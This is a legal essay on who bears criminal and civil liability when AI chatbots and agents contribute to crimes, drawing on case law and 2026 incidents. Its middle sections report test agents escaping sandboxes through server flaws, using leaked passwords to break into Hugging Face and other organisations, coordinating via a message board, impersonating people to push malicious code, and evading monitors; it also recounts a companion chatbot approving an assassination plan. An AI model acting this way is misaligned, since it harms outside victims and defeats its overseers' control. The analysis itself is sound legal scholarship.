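On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had confided in Sarai, an AI companion he had created on the Replika app. Krook recounts that when Chail wrote that he planned to assassinate the Queen, the chatbot replied, "That's very wise." In later replies, it assured him that he could do it.

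Chail pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act 1842, among others. When sentencing him in October 2023, Mr Justice Hilliard accepted that Chail was lonely, depressed and suicidal, and so particularly vulnerable to the encouragement. But the judge also found that Chail had had homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic, and that he meant to kill. Chail received nine years in custody with a further five on extended licence, and the judge ordered that he stay in a secure hospital until he was well enough for prison.

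Encouragement does not cancel intent. Krook points out that if Sarai had been a person, she would probably have been guilty too, since English law treats even a few approving words as enough. Her guilt would not have reduced Chail's, so a chatbot's approval should not reduce it either. He also could not plead duress, because nobody had threatened him.

A chatbot's encouragement can still matter at sentencing. If a chatbot draws a confused person towards a crime they had not considered, a judge has good reason to be lenient. The judge has much less reason if the user brought the plan and kept asking for approval, because many chatbots tend to agree with their users. The log will usually show who raised the idea first. A defendant who relies on the log should expect the prosecution to read out his own messages too. Chail's messages were clear evidence of his purpose.

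### Is strict liability simpler?

Under a strict liability offence, prosecutors would not have to prove a user's state of mind, which could greatly reduce the investigation needed. Investigators in the Palisades case obtained about 40 warrants and searched thousands of private chats, partly to show what sort of person Rinderknecht was. They would have had less reason to read his complaints about loneliness if his state of mind had been legally irrelevant. This is a good argument for strict liability, because searching for evidence of intent invades innocent suspects' privacy and costs the state money.

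But prosecutors would often need the logs even under strict liability. Rinderknecht's lawyer told the first jury that the only question was whether the government could prove he set the fire, according to KEYT. Prosecutors would have had to prove that under strict liability too. Proving that an AI tool caused a particular harm may also require a complete record of what the user asked for and what the tool did.

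A judge who wanted to give Anna a heavier sentence than David would still have to ask what each of them intended. In American courts, the judge can usually decide this at sentencing on the balance of probabilities, without a jury. This would cost less than proving intent at trial, but mainly because the defendant would have less protection. A legislature can save money more fairly by using fewer grades of fault, especially where jurors struggle to tell two grades apart.

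The argument from cost is stronger in civil cases, because a court can set compensation without determining the user's state of mind. Under a negligence rule, it only has to decide whether the user took reasonable care, and it can often do that from the agent's settings and activity records, without examining the user's private writing.

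## Who answers when an AI agent exceeds its instructions?

Emma told her agent to test a system she had permission to test, and it attacked the clinic's instead. If a human tester she hired had done this on purpose, he would be guilty of a crime and she probably would not. An AI agent can't be guilty of a crime, so under a fault standard there may be nobody to convict.

### Innocent agents

People sometimes commit crimes by using someone who doesn't realise what they are doing. In *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840, a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave the child's nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium solution, and told her it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and left the bottle on a mantelpiece, and the nurse's five-year-old son then gave the baby a fatal dose. A jury convicted the mother of murder, and the judges upheld the verdict because the boy's act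 counted as her own. Lawyers call someone in the boy's position an "innocent agent".

The doctrine fits Anna, who wanted the clinic's system to fail and had her agent attack it. It applies even though the agent chose its own method, just as it applied in *Michael*, where the mother had never planned for the boy to find the bottle. The Model Penal Code's version requires the innocent agent to be a person, but a court can reach the same result by treating the AI agent as Anna's instrument, like a dog she had set on someone. US federal law also punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" as if they had done it themselves.

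If Anna's agent had attacked a different clinic by mistake, she would probably still be guilty. In *R v Latimer* (1886), a man swung his belt at another man in a pub and wounded a woman nearby, and the court transferred his intent from the intended victim to the actual one. Guilt is harder to establish if the agent commits a different kind of crime. If a user orders an agent to steal a list of patients and it also wipes the database, the user intended the theft but not the damage. Prosecutors would have to show that the user was at least reckless about the damage, or rely on an offence that requires no fault for it.

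The doctrine of innocent agency attributes the agent's act to the person behind it, but that person must have the guilty mind. If a court attributed the attack on the clinic to Emma, it would establish only that she attacked the clinic by accident. The court could not attribute a guilty mind to her through the agent either, because the law doesn't recognise the agent as having one.

### The responsibility gap

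The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, including the ability to predict its behaviour. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine knows the rules it follows, and an operator who ignores the manual is to blame for what happens. A machine that learns may act on rules that nobody wrote or can read. Matthias concluded that neither its maker nor its operator could fairly be blamed for some of its actions. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would have to face the gap.

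His argument depends on how precisely a person must be able to predict the machine's behaviour. The owner of an aggressive dog can foresee that it may bite someone without knowing whom. Emma couldn't have predicted an attack on this particular clinic, but she might have predicted that an agent with open internet access could go beyond its target, and she could then have restricted where it went. A user can still be at fault if they could have foreseen the general danger and done something about it.

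Criminal law normally treats harm as an accident if everyone involved took reasonable care. AI agents are unusual because their accidents can look just like deliberate crimes, involving stolen passwords and malicious software.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents, so it was their developer, deployer and user. No other company or customer could share the blame for running them, which makes this a fairly clean test of the different levels of fault.

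The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a flaw in software to obtain a secret called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of these tasks. Some agents stuck on them looked elsewhere for answers. OpenAI had blocked their direct access to the internet, but they could download software through an internal server called Artifactory. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this server to reach the internet, found Hugging Face passwords that users had accidentally made public, and used them to get into Hugging Face's systems.

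The agents also left messages for one another on the server, though OpenAI had meant them to work separately. One agent hesitated because the task did not cover real outside systems, but continued after another wrote "GO" on the message board. Other agents refused to take part.

To measure what its models could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with cyberattacks. It also had monitors that check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running them on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

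The table sets out what OpenAI's staff knew at each stage, mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
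| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found the takeover and shut the server down |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resumed after some repairs |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI had not yet detected the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Took control of an OpenAI computing cluster | An alert led staff to stop the tests and discover the link to Hugging Face |

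By then the agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.

### Anthropic's tests and the British ones

The news prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations while trying to find flags on fictional companies' machines. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the test environment, knew that the environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had also switched off its usual misuse filters and monitoring, and had not told the models where they were allowed to look.

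In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and obtained several hundred rows of data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used passwords from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

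In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, when it also disclosed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic had edited the record of Mythos 5's attack to make it clearer that the internet was real, and found that the model usually carried on anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic called the model's conduct reckless, but to convict the company of a crime of recklessness, prosecutors would need evidence of what its staff were aware of.

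The difference between the two explanations would matter more if the user were an outside customer. If a model attacked a stranger because the customer had wrongly told it that everything was simulated, the customer would bear much of the blame. If the model would have attacked even without that claim, the cause would lie more in how the developer trained it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July. It had deliberately given agents internet access, with the developers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent posed as several invented people online to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

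### Did anyone intend it?

OpenAI ordered its agents to hack, but only into test machines that it was entitled to attack. Unlike Latimer, it had no unlawful purpose that a court could transfer to the actual victim. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that its staff wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face, or were practically certain that they would. The same is true of Anthropic and the organisations its models attacked.

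This is a serious obstacle to a prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, suggests using the Act's offence of reckless damage. It says a company may be reckless if it disables safeguards and tests a capable hacking model on a network with a link to the outside. That may be true, but the offence also requires intentional access without authorisation, so recklessness about the damage is not enough.

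The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite don't solve this problem, because both involved intended access. Robert Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche*, a 2021 case about a software update that allegedly damaged cars' systems, the manufacturer meant to send the update to the cars. Cohen and colleagues also cite a June 2026 executive order directing the Attorney General to prioritise prosecutions of people who use AI to break into computers. The order may lead to more investigations, but it cannot change a statute's requirement that a person act "intentionally".

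So even if OpenAI was reckless, it may not have committed this crime. Congress and Parliament could each fix this by making it an offence to recklessly release an agent that breaks in.

### When warnings turn an accident into recklessness

Marjorie Knoller's dogs killed her neighbour Diane Whipple in 2001. Knoller had received many warnings about the dogs, but three courts disagreed about how much she needed to know to be guilty of murder. The trial judge thought she had to know her conduct would probably kill someone, and he ordered a new trial. An appeal court thought it was enough if she knew that someone might be seriously injured. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), the California Supreme Court rejected both standards and required awareness of a danger to human life. Another judge later applied that test and reinstated the murder conviction.

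The disagreement shows that a warning must reveal the right kind of danger. An owner who knows that a dog chews furniture has had no warning that it might kill. Knoller had seen her dogs lunge at people, and a vet had written that the dogs would be a liability in any household.

The self-driving Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a closer parallel to an AI agent. It hit her as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

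Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, which requires recklessness in Arizona, and received three years' probation. It was reasonable to blame her, because she knew her job was to watch the road. But days before the crash, an Uber manager had warned executives by email that the test cars were often in accidents and that some operators seemed poorly trained. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a largely automated system fails. An ordinary user could easily end up in this position, since the user is often easier to identify than an engineer who ignored a warning.

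OpenAI had stronger warnings than Anthropic. When OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, its responders knew that agents in the same kind of test had taken over an internal server, and some staff had known since May that an agent had reached the internet. Prosecutors would have to show that somebody put these facts together and recognised a danger to outsiders, not just to OpenAI's own equipment. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or appreciate its importance. In a 1987 case, a US appeals court allowed jurors to combine what different employees of a bank knew, but combining scattered facts doesn't prove that anyone consciously took the risk.

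Agents had already used strangers' Hugging Face passwords in May and created a small program on the site. If anyone at OpenAI knew this before testing resumed, the company had been warned about the same kind of conduct against the same victim, and this assessment could change. OpenAI has not said when its staff learned of it.

Before restarting, OpenAI also removed a password that the agents shared, blocked the known flaws and limited what the agents could ask of the server. A jury might see these repairs as responsible management, or as evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger and underestimated it. The tests had a valuable purpose, since developers need to know how dangerous a model is before they release it, but that purpose did not require running them without monitors that OpenAI already used elsewhere. On the public evidence, one can argue that OpenAI was reckless, but prosecutors probably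 could not prove it beyond a reasonable doubt.

The case against Anthropic is weaker because nobody there knew that the internet was connected. AISI knew that its models had internet access, and OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in four days before the first of AISI's unauthorised actions. By its own account, AISI had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as the models improved. That sounds more like negligence than recklessness, but it would be much harder to excuse someone who ran such a test today.

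These warnings should count more against some AI users than others. The agents were powerful models that had been told to hack, and most had fewer safeguards than customers get. OpenAI found that the software and instructions in its public system could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer in the same tests. Someone who asks a coding agent to tidy up a spreadsheet has learned little from Hugging Face about their own risk, but Emma has learned more because her agent was probing a login page. If it strayed once and she ran it again with the same settings, she would be in much the same position as Carol.

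### Was it negligent?

Negligence is much easier to establish. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post, published the same day, says they "should have". The second wording would better support a negligence claim by Hugging Face. The takeover found on 5 July was plain enough at the time, even allowing for hindsight, and the monitors were available.

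Anthropic listed the precautions that it and Irregular could have taken, including checking every internet connection before the tests and watching the activity as it happened. It also thought that stating more clearly which systems were off limits would probably have kept the models off the internet. None of these steps is unusual, and Anthropic did not find the first break-in, which happened in January, until August. An ordinary civil court might well conclude that its supervision had been careless.

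Criminal negligence is harder to show because it requires a gross departure from reasonable care. Companies commonly ran such tests without filters, and OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about. Following a common practice can still be unreasonable, but it is less likely to be a gross departure. A conviction would also require a criminal offence that covers negligent intrusion, and neither the American nor the British computer-crime statute contains one.

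### Who "accesses" a website?

When a customer uses a company's AI agent to reach someone else's computer, a court may have to decide whether the customer or the company accessed it. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered this question on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store, and in March it won an order to keep the assistant out. The Ninth Circuit overturned the order because Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers.

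The court's reasoning depended on how the assistant worked, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains. When a user asks it to find a product, it takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions that the user's browser carries out. Amazon's servers therefore receive requests only from the user's computer. The judges read "access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as entering a computer system, and "whoever" as a person. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person", however advanced it may be (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They therefore treated the user as the one who had accessed Amazon.

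The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers guilty of conspiracy or of aiding a crime. Yet their own interpretation makes the shopper the main actor, so the shopper would be the first to blame if the access were unauthorised. That risk is small for most shoppers, because they have valid accounts and, after *Van Buren*, breaking a website's terms is probably not a crime by itself. Amazon can still close their accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

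The decision is narrow. It concerned a temporary order rather than a final judgment, and the judges did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for negligence or another civil wrong. They also left open whether a company with more control over its agent might itself be the one gaining access. That question could soon matter a great deal, because many agents now run on their providers' computers. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, objects that the law could then attribute the same errand for the same user to a different party depending on which machine sent the request.

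Wu would instead ask whom the agent was acting for. An agent doing what its user asked would share the user's permission, unless the provider was using the visit for its own ends. This is a better test for shopping, but it doesn't resolve cases like Emma's. When her agent attacked the clinic, it was neither doing what she had asked nor serving its provider's interests.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning doesn't make Emma guilty either. Even if her agent's attack counts as her access, she didn't intend it. The decision helps identify whose state of mind matters, but it doesn't change what that person must have intended.

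### Lawsuits and a law against blaming the AI

A non-profit group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September 2026. Hugging Face itself had not sued by early October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST is seeking not damages but an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly entering other people's computers, directly or through agents. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

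LASST must first show that it was itself injured. It relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing officials and others about the incident, which a court may find a weak basis for suing over an attack on someone else. It must also prove that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face or caused someone to access it. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. Proof that OpenAI knew agents had misbehaved on an internal server would not by itself show that it knew they would enter Hugging Face.

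*Amazon v. Perplexity* helps LASST somewhat. If an agent is only a tool and its user is the one who gains access, then OpenAI gained access here, since it was the user and its agents were not working through anyone else's browser. However, a federal court's reading of California law does not bind a state court, and the question of knowledge would remain.

LASST also relies on a California law, AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. Such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, which had suggested that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about fares.

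AB 316 does not create strict liability. It preserves other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Emma could not tell a California court that she owed nothing because the agent had acted alone, but she could still argue that she took reasonable care. The law covers civil claims, so prosecutors must still prove intent where the offence requires it. In practice, the law shifts the argument from what the AI did to what the defendant did about it, as a fault standard would.

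Public officials have mostly asked questions so far. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken consumer-protection law. Members of a US Senate subcommittee also wrote to the company. News coverage up to early October 2026 reported no criminal charges over any of these break-ins.

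### An objective standard for people who use agents

The Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin offer a more general answer in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, and an AI system has no intentions in the legal sense. Ayres and Balkin would therefore either treat an AI system as intending the foreseeable results of its actions, or judge the people and companies behind it by an objective standard of reasonable care. They argue that replacing a human worker with an AI agent should not reduce anyone's legal duties.

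This approach works well for compensation, because a company that uses an agent to write about people should not escape a defamation claim merely because no human there meant to say anything false. But it works badly for serious crimes. If a court treated Emma's agent as intending the attack on the clinic and then attributed that intent to her, she could face the same charge as Anna. Even the milder version would punish users who, like David, had only been negligent.

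Under any objective standard, a court must also decide what a reasonable user would have foreseen. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), the law professor Andrew Selbst doubts that this will be easy when people rely on AI to help them make decisions, such as a doctor using a diagnostic system. These systems are often useful because they find patterns that people can't see, which also makes their errors hard to spot. The doctor may know that the system is wrong in one case out of fifty but can't tell which one. If courts treat every such error as unforeseeable, victims get nothing, but if they treat them all as foreseeable, a careful doctor may be able to avoid liability only by not using the system. Selbst also points out that people are bad at supervising machines that nearly always work, as the Tempe crash showed.

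The 2026 break-ins support some of his doubts. The agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to controlling much more of it in under 13 hours, faster than most users would review a log. Anthropic tested new monitors for reckless conduct, and they would have missed Mythos 5's attack because they relied on its written claims that nothing was real. A court can hardly expect Emma to do better by reading the same reasoning when the developer's own monitors would have failed.

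But unlike Selbst's doctor, who can't check a diagnosis without repeating much of the work, Emma could limit the agent's network connection to the system she was testing without predicting what the agent might do. Written instructions are less dependable, because some of OpenAI's agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway. A court could reasonably expect a professional tester to set a technical limit of this kind. It should expect less of someone using a consumer product that offers no such setting, and may do better to ask why the company that sold the product left the setting out.

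## When does a company share the guilt for a user's crime?

Anna needed a capable coding agent to crash the clinic's booking system. The company that supplied it knew when it released the agent that some users would attack websites with it. A friend who set up the agent so that Anna could attack the clinic would be guilty too. The company usually would not be, because secondary liability (liability for helping or encouraging someone else's wrong) normally requires intent that the wrong succeed.

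### Help and intent

US federal law punishes anyone who aids or abets a crime as though they had committed it. The helper must act to further the crime and intend it to succeed. In 1938 Judge Learned Hand wrote that a helper must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about", and Justice Kagan quoted him in the Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025).

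Kagan added that failing to prevent a crime rarely counts as help, unless the defendant had a separate duty to act. A business is also unlikely to become an accomplice just because its ordinary service sometimes helps a criminal. For example, a shopkeeper who knows that a few customers will misuse her goods does not share their guilt.

American courts can convict a company of a crime that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. Prosecutors must prove the company's intent through the intent of the people who work there, not through its AI system.

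Intent is easiest to infer when a supplier treats a criminal customer differently from everyone else. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), a mail-order pharmacy sold morphine to a small-town doctor who was distributing it illegally. He bought at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, while a typical doctor bought 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so he was buying about 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him special discounts, pressed him to buy more and kept selling to him after law enforcement warned it. The Supreme Court held that the pharmacy could be convicted as a participant in his crime.

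A supplier who merely tolerates a customer's crime may not share the guilt. Sheppard (2026), in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, describes *People v. Lauria*, a 1967 California case about a man who ran a telephone answering service. He knew that some of his customers were prostitutes, but he gave them no special service and had no stake in their business. The court held that his knowledge did not make him a criminal. But prostitution was only a misdemeanour, and the court left open whether knowledge might be enough for a serious felony. *Lauria* is therefore weaker protection for a company whose staff know that a customer is planning a murder.

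Some laws punish people who knowingly help with a crime, even if they don't want it to happen. In New York, a person commits "criminal facilitation" by providing the means for a felony while believing it probable that the recipient intends a crime. The basic offence is a misdemeanour, so New York grades helpers by fault, much as other laws grade the main offender. Even this offence would not cover most AI companies, because it depends on what the helper believed about a particular person.

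### Backpage and FedEx

Two American prosecutions show how hard it is to prove intent from evidence of knowledge. Just Security compares the case against the managers of Backpage, a website known for prostitution advertisements, with the case against the delivery company FedEx.

In 2018 federal prosecutors charged seven people who had created or run Backpage, mainly with facilitating prostitution. This was a crime of their own, but it required much the same intent as aiding and abetting. The indictment alleged that Backpage's staff deleted explicit offers of sex for money and published the edited advertisements, taught advertisers how to get past the site's own rules, and capped the number of reports they sent to the national centre for missing and exploited children. When Craigslist, a competitor, closed its adult section, Backpage tried to win over its advertisers.

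Two executives pleaded guilty and testified against the others. A jury convicted three more in 2023, although it found co-founder Michael Lacey guilty of only one count, money laundering. It acquitted two lower-ranking employees.

Prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 with conspiring to distribute drugs for online pharmacies that sold them without valid prescriptions. They said federal agencies and Congress had warned the company several times, and that it had kept shipping even after some pharmacy owners were arrested and convicted. UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations, but FedEx went to trial in 2016 before a judge without a jury. The judge asked to hear from two federal drug agents who had dealt with FedEx regularly and never told it to stop shipping for online pharmacies. Four days into the trial, prosecutors dropped the case without explanation.

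Just Security attributes the different outcomes to how specific the help was, whom it served and how the company built its business. The table also applies these factors to a typical chatbot company.

| | Backpage | FedEx | Typical chatbot company |
|---|---|---|---|
| How specific was the help? | Staff rewrote illegal advertisements and coached advertisers | The same delivery service as for any customer | Answers fit each request, but employees rarely see them |
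| Whom did it serve? | Mainly people advertising prostitution | Mostly lawful customers | Mostly lawful users |
| How was the business built? | Around profits from prostitution advertisements | Around general deliveries | Around general use, usually with filters against misuse |

A chatbot company resembles FedEx, except that its help is more specific. FedEx carried a sealed parcel, whereas a chatbot can correct a fraudster's letter line by line. If an employee did that, it would look a lot like the editing at Backpage. But specific help counts against a defendant because it suggests that someone understood the crime and chose to assist. When software produces the help automatically, prosecutors have to find that choice elsewhere, such as in a decision to train the model on successful scams.

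Two cases are a thin basis for a general test, and FedEx did not win a ruling that a company may ignore warnings. But the factors are still enough to identify the worst offenders. Someone who strips the safeguards from a model, advertises it on a forum for fraudsters and helps customers get their messages past banks' filters would resemble Backpage, even if the model also had harmless uses.

### From video recorders to internet providers

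Civil courts have dealt with similar questions more often, mostly in copyright lawsuits. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because some people used it to copy programmes illegally. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later.

A company that promotes unlawful uses of its product can be liable even if the product also has lawful uses. In *Grokster* (2005), two companies distributed file-sharing software. They advertised it to people who had used earlier services for piracy, added no filters and earned more as use increased. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury could find them liable for encouraging infringement.

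In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul sued social media companies for aiding and abetting it. They said the companies knew the group recruited and raised money on their platforms, had not done enough to remove it, and had promoted its posts through their algorithms. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim because the companies had given the group no special treatment and had little connection to the attack.

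In *Smith & Wesson*, the Mexican government sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. A federal statute blocks most lawsuits over the criminal misuse of guns, with an exception for manufacturers that knowingly break gun laws. Mexico tried to use the exception by arguing that the companies had aided dealers' illegal sales, so the Court had to apply the criminal test for aiding a crime. The case, though civil, is therefore an unusually good guide to how the Court would treat an AI company in a criminal prosecution.

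The manufacturers knew that some dealers sold guns illegally, but they sold through wholesalers, and Mexico's complaint did not name the dealers or a particular illegal sale. Mexico also argued that some designs were meant to attract cartels, including a pistol called "El Jefe" (the boss). The Court replied that such designs might also appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans. All nine justices ruled against Mexico. Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is not an accomplice to every independent retailer "whom it fails to make follow the law", a line quoted at the top of The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025).

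The newest decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices linking particular connections to piracy. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

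On 25 March 2026, the Court ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it. A service counts as tailored to infringement only if it has no substantial lawful use. A provider is not liable merely because it knows that some customers infringe and does too little about it.

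The U.S. Department of Justice had backed Cox in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners* (2025). Ochoa notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the majority seems to have rejected an older standard, under which a company was liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was too narrow. She wrote that a provider could safely sell a connection under that rule to a customer who announced that his last provider had cut him off for years of piracy. She would have kept the ordinary rules of aiding and abetting, which sometimes allow a court to infer intent from near-certain knowledge. For example, a person who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot someone may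 be liable even if they would rather he didn't. But she thought the music companies could not prove that Cox meant to help anyone infringe.

Any general-purpose AI tool would easily pass the majority's test for lawful uses. But *Cox* is a copyright decision, and Thomas relied partly on Congress not having written secondary liability into the Copyright Act. Courts do not have to extend it to fraud or hacking. The facts also differ. Cox could tell which connection someone had used but not who was using it, and could not directly control what they did. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers receives every request and can refuse to answer.

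Sotomayor's approach suits AI crimes better because it separates general knowledge of misuse from knowledge of a specific crime. Every large AI company knows that some users are criminals, and treating that as intent would make all of these companies accomplices. An employee who reads a user's detailed plan to rob a particular pensioner, and then helps improve it, has much more specific knowledge. A court should be able to infer that the employee meant to help, even if the product has millions of honest users.

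### A lower threshold in Germany

German law can make providers accomplices on weaker evidence of intent. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) concludes that when a user generates illegal images of child sexual abuse, the user is the main offender and the person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding the crime. The team, based mainly at the University of Passau, included two public prosecutors who specialise in cybercrime.

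Only individuals can commit crimes under German law, so a prosecutor would charge the company's legal representative, or an independent developer or researcher, rather than the company. This offence requires at least "conditional intent", which roughly means that a person sees that a result may follow and accepts it. Negligence is not enough. Conditional intent demands less than purpose or practical certainty, so a German court might convict a developer who would go free in America.

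Safeguards are important evidence of whether the provider accepted the risk of misuse. According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, a provider with state-of-the-art protection against these images is unlikely to be guilty of aiding the user, while missing or outdated protection may show that the provider accepted the risk. For a model that people download and run themselves, the relevant safeguards are those in place at the time of the download. For a model that the provider still controls, the safeguards must be up to date each time a user makes a request.

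If someone other than the original developer has modified the model, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last, because the developer is further removed from the crime. A provider that unknowingly stores illegal images is not automatically liable, but it must block or remove them without delay once it learns of them. Knowingly letting users share such images through the service could amount to aiding their distribution.

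Banning illegal images in the terms of use does not protect a provider, and a prosecutor might even use the ban as evidence that the provider foresaw the risk. But foreseeing a risk is different from accepting it. A provider that enforces its ban shows that it does not accept the risk, and the Supreme Court counted Cox's warnings and suspensions in its favour. The ban seems damaging only when the provider did nothing to enforce it.

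The Passau conclusions are an interpretation by scholars and prosecutors, not a court ruling, and they cover one especially grave crime. If applied more widely, a standard based on accepting risk could expose any developer who knows that no filter is perfect to criminal liability. German law softens this a little by setting a lower sentencing range for helpers than for main offenders, whereas American federal law sets the same maximum for both.

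### When the company itself is reckless

Prosecutors can also ignore the user's crime and charge a company with causing the harm through its own recklessness. In that case, they would not have to prove that anyone at the company wanted a crime to succeed.

The best-known attempt to convict a company over deaths involving its product was the Ford Pinto case. In 1978 a van hit the back of a Pinto in Indiana, and the fuel tank caught fire and killed the three young women inside. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide, arguing that its executives had known the design was dangerous and left it unchanged to save money. A jury acquitted the company in 1980. Just Security treats the case as proof that prosecutors can bring such a charge but will find it hard to win.

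An AI company would have another defence, because courts often treat a deliberate crime by someone else as breaking the chain of causation. A user who plans a murder with a chatbot's help makes a deliberate choice, whereas nobody in the Indiana crash meant to hurt anyone.

In 2024, Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their 15-year-old son shot and killed four students at his school. His father had bought him the gun four days earlier. On the morning of the shooting, school staff showed the parents a violent drawing their son had made, and they left him at school. Prosecutors had to prove only that the parents had been grossly negligent and that such a crime was foreseeable, not that either parent wanted the shooting.

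The Crumbleys had clear warnings about one boy and one gun, but an AI company with millions of users will rarely have warnings that specific. According to Just Security, prosecuting a developer would probably require comparable facts, such as repeated, credible warnings that people were using a model for specific, imminent and serious harm, followed by a decision not to adopt feasible and widely recognised safeguards.

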